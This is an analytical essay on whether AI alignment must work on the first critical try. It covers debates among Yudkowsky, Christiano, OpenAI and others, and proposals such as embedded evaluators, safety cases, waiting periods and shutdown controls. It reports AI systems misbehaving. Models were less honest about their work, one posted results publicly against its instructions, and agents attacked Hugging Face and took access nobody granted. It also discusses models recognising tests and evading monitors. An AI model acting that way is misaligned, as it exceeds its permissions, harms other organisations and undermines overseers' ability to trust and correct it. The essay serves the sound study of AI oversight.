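In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, which he defined as those that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters by trial and error because there were always survivors who could change their habits. An existential disaster would leave nobody able to do that, so people have to foresee it and pay for prevention in advance. Bostrom's list of possible causes included a badly programmed superintelligence. Asked to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn the solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked.

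He counted the first atomic bomb test as the earliest human-made existential risk, because some of those involved had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could study that danger before the test with calculations based on physics they already understood. Nobody has comparable equations for how an AI system's behavior changes as it becomes more capable.

The third premise is true by definition if the failure is an existential disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) contrasts such disasters with catastrophes that affect about a tenth of humanity, after which the survivors could still recover and learn. But the definition doesn't settle whether an AI system that resists correction would cause an existential disaster, since people might overcome its resistance after a week.

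Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the argument to AI in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky writes that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. One of his examples is a system that could build something smarter than itself on computers it had hacked. He thinks people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

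The same essay gives several reasons for the second premise. Developers can't train a system by letting it try to kill them and then correcting it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope its good behavior carries over to dangerous ones. A weak system also can't realistically overpower its developers, so nobody can observe what it would do if it could. A repair may stop working as the system grows more intelligent, and a rapid gain in capability could bring out many problems at about the same time.

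Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks this would be hard, because they would have to foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them and find solutions that still worked in the more powerful system.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case for general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a gap between the time before an AI system could kill everyone and the time after, and compare crossing it to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs once it has left. The comparison understates the difficulty, because a probe does not try to mislead its engineers and they know a good deal about conditions in space before launch.

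### How much weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano published the best-known reply from inside the field, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, in the same year as Yudkowsky's essay. He accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but argues that people can still learn from experiments and failures before then. For example, researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures to study, and standards for understanding a model's inner workings that they can't yet meet. Yudkowsky also says that weaker systems can provide all sorts of information, but the two disagree about how much of it will still apply to stronger ones.

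One dispute is about deception. Suppose twenty alignment problems appear one by one as systems become more capable, and the tenth is that the system learns to behave well only for show. Yudkowsky argues that about half of the problems would first appear in systems that might hide them. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they have lost regardless of the later problems, and if they succeed, they can see the remaining ten and work on them. The later problems therefore add less to the total risk than one would expect from their number. This reply is sound if developers can tell whether they have solved deception, but a model that recognizes tests could make a partial solution look complete.

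They also disagree about the size of the final step. Yudkowsky expects a drastic change in conditions between the safe systems and the dangerous one. Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually rises, so no single step is very large. He also thinks that AI systems able to double the pace of AI research could greatly speed up alignment research. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* includes the objection that gradual progress could still end in a jump. Developers might struggle to stop at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more capable than people, and some plans for defending against misaligned AI depend on such a system.

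OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra gives each side some support. The company's head of safety systems, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, said the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was less honest about what it had done. This fits Yudkowsky's warning that a newer model could lose some of the good behavior of the one before it, though the cause may have been a difference in training rather than greater capability. But OpenAI caught the problem in testing before release and could learn from it.

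Tests of a single model can also miss what many models do together. Zittrain told the Harvard Gazette that communication between models creates a "horizontal" uncertainty, on top of the uncertainty about how later generations will differ from earlier ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, communicated through a message board.

Christiano is more pessimistic about institutions than about the science, because companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was easy because, according to Altman, the model would not have been good for users. Holding back a misaligned model that users love is harder, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

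### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI has defended trial and error under the name "iterative deployment", which means releasing increasingly capable systems and learning from how people use them. *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, attributes the policy to a change in the company's view of how AI progresses. OpenAI used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers can only practice for that moment by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI did this when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model.

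OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, each system is the best available guide to the next, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release also gives society time to adjust to more capable AI, which OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* says is necessary.

However, smooth progress in capability can still have sudden consequences. Suppose a system has to defeat five safeguards to escape, and the first version can defeat one and each later version one more. The fifth version is the first that can escape, although it improved no more than the earlier ones did. OpenAI partly allowed for this in 2025 by describing lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive.

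Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the policy's burden of proof favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If the second premise is right, such evidence may not appear until it is too late to act on.

Repairs to weaker systems could make the first serious failure worse. Some philosophers point out that if a failure is certain, and more capable systems do more damage when they fail, then a safeguard that only delays the failure increases the damage, because the system will be more capable by the time it fails. This reasoning doesn't apply if the safeguard might prevent the failure, or if people use the extra time to prepare.

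OpenAI still considered its policy of iterative deployment a success in July 2026, writing that its experience with one model had reinforced the policy's value. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this model, which was built to work unsupervised for long periods and misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI had limited it to monitored internal use. In one case, the model posted its results on a public website after being told to share them only on Slack. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sessions instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. But limiting the model to internal use had not kept all its effects inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but outsiders had already seen the method and later used it in their own work.

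The post appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Those agents had harmed another company during testing, so OpenAI could no longer treat release as the point at which a model first becomes dangerous. It has since moved its checks earlier:

- In August, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.
- In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs continues.
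- In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It acknowledged that these requirements slow releases down.

Under these rules, developers have to show that continuing is safe, which partly answers Brundage's objection. But OpenAI still bases its evidence on the systems it has. It treats safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as something to aim for. OpenAI comes close to accepting the second premise when it says that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

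OpenAI also says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on isolating and monitoring its models. For the first system able to resist correction, those defenses would have to work on the first attempt too.

### The normal-technology view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, mainly dispute the first premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what it can affect. Organizations adopt new technology only as fast as their staff, procedures and regulators can adjust, and they are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital would not let an AI system run intensive care until the system had proved reliable at less critical work. A badly flawed system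 would therefore tend to fail where people could recover from the damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They recommend resilience, which means strengthening institutions so that society can absorb failures it did not predict. For example, stronger computer security helps against both criminals and AI agents, even if nobody predicted which would attack.

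The argument is strongest for the economy as a whole and weaker inside AI companies, which adopt their own systems much faster than hospitals do. In the incidents of 2026, agents obtained access that nobody had granted, which also weakens the assumption that a system has only the power people give it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the same incidents to support their view. Hugging Face had no warning but still contained the attack within two days of the break-in, which is the kind of resilience they recommend. Whether that would be enough against a much more capable attacker depends on how fast defenders improve. Resilience also helps only if a failure leaves enough people and institutions able to respond.

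### What speed adds

The faster AI improves, the less developers can learn from intermediate systems. Suppose one model is the first to show early signs of a serious problem, and a model four capability doublings later could resist correction. How much developers learn in between depends on how quickly capability doubles and how often they train a new model.

| Capability doubles every | New model every | Models between the two | Time with each before the next arrives |
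|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 3 | 4 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 1 | 4 months |
| 1 month | 4 months | 0 | None to study |
| 1 month | 1 month | 3 | 1 month |

If capability grows faster but developers release models at the same rate, they skip the intermediate systems. If they also release models faster, they get the same number of systems but less time with each. At one new model a month, they would have released two more during the 64 days OpenAI took to correct the failure behind the Hugging Face attack. AI could help people study each model faster, but experiments that need weeks of real use would still take weeks.

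Mowshowitz thinks this is already a problem. Less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI had a successor that it was deciding not to release. He called the release cycle too fast, but welcomed the decision to skip a version and learn from the failure.

Speed also widens the gap between what a company uses internally and what the public has seen. If a company uses each model internally for four months before release, the public's newest model is one doubling behind when capability doubles every four months, and four doublings behind when it doubles every month. With that delay, in the last row of the table, the public would first see the model with the early signs on the day the company had one that could resist correction. OpenAI's hope that society will adjust and Narayanan and Kapoor's reliance on slow adoption both depend on outsiders getting experience in time. Some of this gap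 exists now, since METR's data on Anthropic included three unreleased models.

### Weak and strong recursion

In November 2026, Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, distinguished between weak and strong recursion. The distinction helps show where the sides agree. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making better versions of itself, as when metalworkers used iron to make more iron, or railroads carried the materials for new track. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

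Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong recursion. METR's finding about Anthropic concerned well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people specify those tasks. That inference is shaky, because METR was describing the kind of task it measured the models on, not the work Claude does in building them. Anthropic's staff gave better evidence for his conclusion when they told METR that AI mostly helped them with their own research.

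Ball and the defenders of the first-attempt argument agree that people should not hand AI development over to AI. Ball supports laws against doing so, and says that people must be in control in practice, not only in name. They differ over weak recursion, which Ball would not ban. He thinks it might bring faster gains over the next year or so than any so far, with greater risks. But the same abilities could lead to new medicines and materials, and every leading company's safety plan relies on AI to monitor other AI systems and help with alignment research.

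Weak recursion could still produce a system that is able to resist correction. The first premise concerns what a system can do, whether or not people directed the research that led to it. The boundary between weak and strong recursion may also be hard to see from inside a company. Christiano expects AI systems to get gradually better at improving themselves, with no crucial threshold, so a company could move from one to the other without deciding to. If people approve work that they no longer read or understand, they may already have lost the practical control that Ball wants to protect.

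### What would favor each view

The two sides expect different things from the models that come before the critical one.

| What to watch in successive models | If weaker systems are a good guide | If they are a poor guide |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | They keep working as capability grows | They fail or come undone |
| New kinds of failure | They appear first in mild forms that developers predicted | They appear suddenly, several at once |
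| Planted deception | Monitors keep finding it in stronger models | Monitors find less of it with each generation |

The important evidence for judging the normal-technology view is whether AI systems stay within the access people give them, and whether ordinary institutions contain those that don't.

Developers could make these tests more informative by writing down, before they train each model, which failures they expect and how often. Accurate predictions over many generations would support Christiano and OpenAI. The record from 2026 is not encouraging, since OpenAI's tests did not reveal the failures of its long-running model in advance.

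Successful repairs to weaker systems would be only weak evidence that those systems are a good guide to the first one able to resist correction, because people who expect a sudden failure at the end also expect most earlier repairs to work. Suppose someone considers the two views equally likely, and each repair has a 95% chance of lasting into the next model if weaker systems are a good guide and a 90% chance if they are a poor one. After ten repairs in a row have lasted, the probability that weaker systems are a good guide rises from 50% to only about 63%. A single failed repair would instead have lowered it from 50% to 33%, which is a larger change than ten successes produce.

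Defenders of the first-attempt argument also face a difficulty, because they can explain away any number of good results by saying that the real danger has not appeared yet. Zittrain mentioned a similar complaint to the Harvard Gazette, that nobody can rebut a problem defined as impossible to define. To answer this complaint, defenders would have to say in advance which results, from which models, would change their minds.

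## Proposals for keeping humans in control of AI development

People can correct a failure if they finish before the AI system can stop them. Proposals for keeping humans in control aim to reveal failures sooner, slow AI improvement, make correction harder to block, or keep a means of repair available. Many proposals do more than one, so the table lists each under its main effect.

| Main effect | Proposals | Main cost | How it could become a formality |
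|---|---|---|---|
| People notice failures sooner | Embedded evaluators, measures of research automation | Staff time and the risk of leaked secrets | The company controls what outsiders see and publish |
| AI improves more slowly | Waiting periods, speed limits, pauses | Delayed benefits and ground lost to competitors | Exemptions cover most of the work |
| Correction becomes harder to block | Safety cases, isolated training, human approval of critical steps | Slower research | Reviewers approve everything |
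| A means of repair stays available | Shutdown controls, emergency plans | Drills and spare capacity | Nobody tests the plan |

### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators have usually tested AI models shortly before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they also work inside the leading AI companies, with ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models, check whether it follows its own safety practices, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

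Evaluators who can talk to several teams might recognize a failure that no single team understands, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

Both companies had begun to bring in evaluators by late November. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

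1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behavior.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Six people can read only a little of what a company's agents write. At ten minutes per record, they could check about 25,000 records in four months of full-time reading. A random sample of that size would give them a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one record in 8,000. They will probably learn more by examining what the graders reward and which agents the monitors cover.

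The contract limits what Apollo can tell the public. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

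Companies have a legitimate reason to limit what evaluators publish, since an evaluator could take secrets to a competitor. But judging a model's risk may require the same information. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the negotiations said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, after both had endorsed evaluators' independence. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text.

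Money can also compromise evaluators' independence. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits that use their own funding avoid this conflict, but they have far less money than the AI companies.

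Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

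Even full access would not make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to predict from test results how a model will behave in other settings. Embedded evaluators can partly make up for this by looking at how companies use their models.

### Measuring how much research AI does

Evaluators could track changes in oversight more easily if companies measured them consistently. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research. Several concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

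Suppose a company's research needs 10,000 hours of review a month but gets only 8,000. Automation then triples the amount of work to review, while better tools let reviewers do the equivalent of 20,000 hours. The amount of review has more than doubled, but the shortfall has grown from 2,000 hours to 10,000.

The paper recommends that companies start with metrics they can collect fairly easily, such as how their researchers spend their time, what permissions their AI systems have, and how often they use AI in high-stakes decisions. Controlled trials that compare people with AI would take much more effort. Governments could confidentially collect sensitive figures, such as how companies divide their computing power and how often AI systems try to subvert oversight, and perhaps publish only industry totals.

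A company could make any single metric look good, for instance by reporting that people made every high-stakes decision when they only signed recommendations written by AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest reading the metrics together. They would worry if AI use in such decisions and the number of defects found in AI-generated work both rose.

Incident counts also depend on what a company includes. Olson (2026) mentions in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these cases had caused no known harm. A regulator would learn little from a total that counted minor shortcuts together with attempts to disable monitoring.

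Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to require reports on similar measures and to supervise leading companies through embedded auditors. They have more than 20 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). The public now depends mostly on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that recent transparency laws did not focus on indicators of research automation.

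### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to AI.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would apply while a model is still in training. This is a higher standard than checking a finished model, because a model can do harm during training.

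The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main guidelines. Under these guidelines, developers should have both people and AI agents check training data, and adjust graders to penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. They should track how often models recognize that they are being tested, and stop further work if the rate passes a set limit. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model that learns to please the grader might stop writing down its real reasons. Developers should also store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them, and make serious alerts pause the run automatically.

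Each of these measures would make correction more reliable. Records that can't be altered, for example, help investigators even if an agent tries to hide what it did. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model could complete training under them and then cause a failure while helping to build its successor. OpenAI reviews internal and public use separately.

The company writes the safety case's argument, collects the evidence and decides whether both are good enough. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A safety case could become a formality if the people writing it knew the training run would continue anyway and looked only for evidence in favor. Outside assessors could make this less likely. OpenAI describes their first assessments as a complement to its safety cases, and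 Apollo makes four specific claims that readers can check.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a developer's safety argument. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found the evidence for this inadequate and agreed only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Anthropic's argument relied partly on a small staff survey, whose summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

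### Company thresholds and promises to pause

AI companies also set capability thresholds in advance, so that crossing one triggers stronger safeguards. Their thresholds for AI research differ considerably. The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and Anthropic's current policy.

| Company | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
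| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI outperforms human research scientists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024 for several months |
| Anthropic | AI dramatically accelerates progress |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use makes progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

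The same acceleration could therefore meet one company's threshold and fall far short of another's. Even if METR's measure of Anthropic's pace matched OpenAI's, a doubling would be well below the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's "Critical" definition. Yet according to Dean Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Anthropic told prospective investors in fall 2026 that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration.

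A threshold based on observed speed also takes effect late. If progress has to run at five times its 2024 rate for four months before anyone declares the threshold crossed, the company will by then have made as much progress as 20 months at the 2024 rate would have produced. OpenAI's alternative test, whether an AI agent outperforms human research scientists, might give an earlier warning if somebody could measure that reliably.

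Once a company crosses a threshold, its own managers and board mostly decide what to do. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists internal safety councils at Google DeepMind and an advisory group at OpenAI that reports to management and a board committee. Under Anthropic's plan, high-risk cases went to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body intended to represent the public interest. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

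METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early policies and found that all provided for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally promised a pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic weakened this commitment in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy now relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

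This exception could cover most situations. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If two companies are level, neither has a significant lead and both can continue, even with inadequate safeguards. Before the policy, Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposed a similar exception. Companies would commit to a maximum safe speed, except when keeping the commitment would put them behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". That wording is stricter, because a company would have to show that its competitor was less careful as well as close behind.

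Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. In November it postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would wait longer if necessary. But the public can't count on the company to do this again when a delay would be more expensive.

### What human approval requires

People can't approve everything AI agents do, so companies have to choose which decisions to reserve for them. Actions that nobody can undo are the clearest candidates, as Waghmare and Sufi's rule for their R4 class suggests. People should also approve changes to graders, monitoring and agents' permissions, because one bad change can affect every later model. They should also decide whether to use a new model to build its successor.

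Human approval is a real check only if reviewers have enough time to consider each request. Suppose a company's AI agents send 300 requests a day, and a careful decision takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours a day, which is more than 12 people can do in eight-hour shifts. With four reviewers, each request gets about six minutes. If only 60 of the requests are important enough to need a person, three reviewers can give each one the full 20 minutes. Requiring approval for fewer decisions can therefore make oversight stronger, provided the important requests are identified correctly and the agents don't choose them.

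The reviewer must also understand the change. A manager might read a technically correct description and still not realize that a new grader has stopped checking for permission violations. Companies could have agents show how the old and new graders score the same examples, and then have a person choose more examples to compare.

A reviewer who understands the danger also needs the authority to refuse, which OpenAI's tone team lacked with GPT-4o. A stronger rule would block an irreversible action unless a named person approves it in time. OpenAI's new procedure for its most serious alerts already has a default of this kind.

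Finally, reviewers need a workable alternative to whatever they reject. They can reject a new grader and keep the old one if it still works, but they may feel unable to reject the only model that can run the company's software, even if the rules allow it.

An approval rate near 100% could mean that reviewers have become complacent, or that most requests are sound. Companies could test human reviewers by planting some dangerous requests, as they can with AI reviewers. They could also check whether anyone suffered professionally for refusing a real request.

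### Waiting periods and speed limits

Pace limits affect the whole improvement loop, while approval rules affect individual decisions. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as influencing when developers in a country, or in the world, build AI above a specified capability level. The group previously put an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but now thinks it may be better to start with domestic rules.

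Amodei argued in September that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models offer far more to study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time to improve alignment. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

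*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls more specifically for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Punto Informatico describes the fifth as stopping development when it crosses certain thresholds.

The speed limit is a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it to build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for new models that advance the frontier, but exempts safety research. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

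A wait of the same length has a larger relative effect as development gets faster. The table is based on the assumption that the wait adds its full length to each cycle of building a model and using it to build the next.

| Length of a cycle without a wait | Cycles per year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
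| 5 days | 73 | 19.2 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait limits the loop to about four cycles a year, and a 14-day wait to about 26, however fast the AI becomes. Neither limits how much capability a company gains in each cycle. Either one would slow development less than the table suggests if the company kept using an older model to improve the next one during the wait.

Two weeks is short compared with the time people have needed to understand failures. OpenAI took 64 days to correct the failure behind the Hugging Face attack. If the model involved had been new when that failure began, a 14-day wait would have ended 50 days before OpenAI finished correcting it. A 90-day wait would have been long enough.

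A waiting period could become a formality if companies split one large advance into several small updates, none of which counted as a new frontier model. They might also relabel capability research as safety research. Embedded evaluators could check for both, using records of when training ended and what the company then used the model for.

Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest a different kind of limit, on how fast capability may grow. This would address large jumps within a cycle, but it would require measuring the growth, and METR found at Anthropic that the result depends heavily on the method. A company with a limit of 1.5 could argue for a method that put its growth below the limit, while its regulator argued for one that put it above.

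Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Anthropic also delayed the internal use of a frontier model, moved some of its development staff to safety work and planned to transfer another 100 people. Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, which suggests that investors were not alarmed.

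### Shutdown controls and emergency plans

If slower development and better monitoring fail, people still need a way to stop the system. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can, within 35 seconds of a stop order, end further output from models doing research. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project doesn't have to build its own off switch.

Agents in the Hugging Face attack took an average of one or two recorded actions in 35 seconds. Most of the delay would therefore come before the order, while people noticed the failure and decided what to do. The control also can't stop programs a model has already started or reach copies of the model on other people's machines.

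Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend monitoring high-stakes AI research experiments and building in the option to shut them down. They would also require such research to run in secure, isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection. Isolation makes it harder for a system to escape and easier for people to find everything it changed. But it also makes research less convenient, and employees under pressure may ask for more and more exceptions.

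For failures that a company can't contain, the paper calls for government emergency plans that cover loss of control, major cyber or biological incidents, and international instability. Governments could test these plans with exercises in which a company shuts down a system it relies on and tries to keep working. An untested plan may depend on software or staff that would not be available in a real emergency.

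Countries may not agree to slow AI development unless each can check that the others have done so, and developing the tools for checking would take time. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the US government's AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. This would give governments the option of a later agreement without committing them to it.

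### Laws and accords

California and the European Union have the main legal requirements, but these only partly cover AI that companies use internally. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets this law and the EU AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight.

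Neither law sets a pace for recursive self-improvement. Companies can also write the required documents without using them to make decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for the California law and kept another for its own decisions. He supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write rules for them that an unwilling company would find hard to game.

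On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary federal agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and alignment and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI presented its November agreements with evaluators as fulfilling this promise. The accord doesn't give evaluators a legal right to enter a company or publish what they find.

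Congress may become more active on AI in 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers from January and that their leaders have called for AI legislation. Trump could veto a bill. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they comply with the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

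The United States and China have also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This could help people notice a failure that crosses borders, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow down.

### Objections to slowing down

Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate on pacing. The main practical objection to slowing down is that a company or country that does so alone may achieve nothing except losing its lead. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its next training run. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump has rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called Amodei's first proposal an attempt to restrain Chinese AI.

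Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60- to 90-day wait delayed every new generation of American models by that full period and Chinese developers didn't slow down, the lead would disappear after roughly two to six generations. This is why he combines pacing with export controls on chips and stronger protection against the theft of models. He also opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That objection becomes stronger if the export controls and protection against theft prove weak.

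Pacing AI development also delays its benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The harm from pacing depends on how much it delays such work. Medical researchers could keep using existing models in the meantime, but patients would lose whatever a better model could have contributed.

These delays might not improve safety if AI progress doesn't accelerate much further. According to the September paper, an intelligence explosion is far from certain. With a 120-day cycle, a 14-day wait reduces the number of cycles by at most about 10%, which is a fairly small loss to accept as a precaution. A 90-day wait reduces it by up to 43%, so justifying it requires stronger evidence of danger.

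Another concern is who would hold the power to slow AI down. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan includes no checks on the regulators themselves. He adds that established companies can afford the lawyers to shape the rules and shut out newcomers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition can make AI more dangerous, but doesn't think Amodei should set the pace. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

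A law could reduce this danger by limiting the agency's discretion, requiring it to publish its reasons for each extension, and letting companies appeal to a court. The danger would remain if companies set the pace themselves. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that if AI replaces most researchers, a handful of people could make the most dangerous decisions with few checks on them.

Ball accepts much of the case for outside scrutiny. He supports embedded evaluators, audits, strong cybersecurity and disclosure of worrying incidents, even those that caused no harm. But he warns that fear of runaway self-improvement could lead governments to restrict every use of AI in AI research. He compares this to the climate movement, which he thinks went from opposing carbon emissions to treating energy use in general as harmful.

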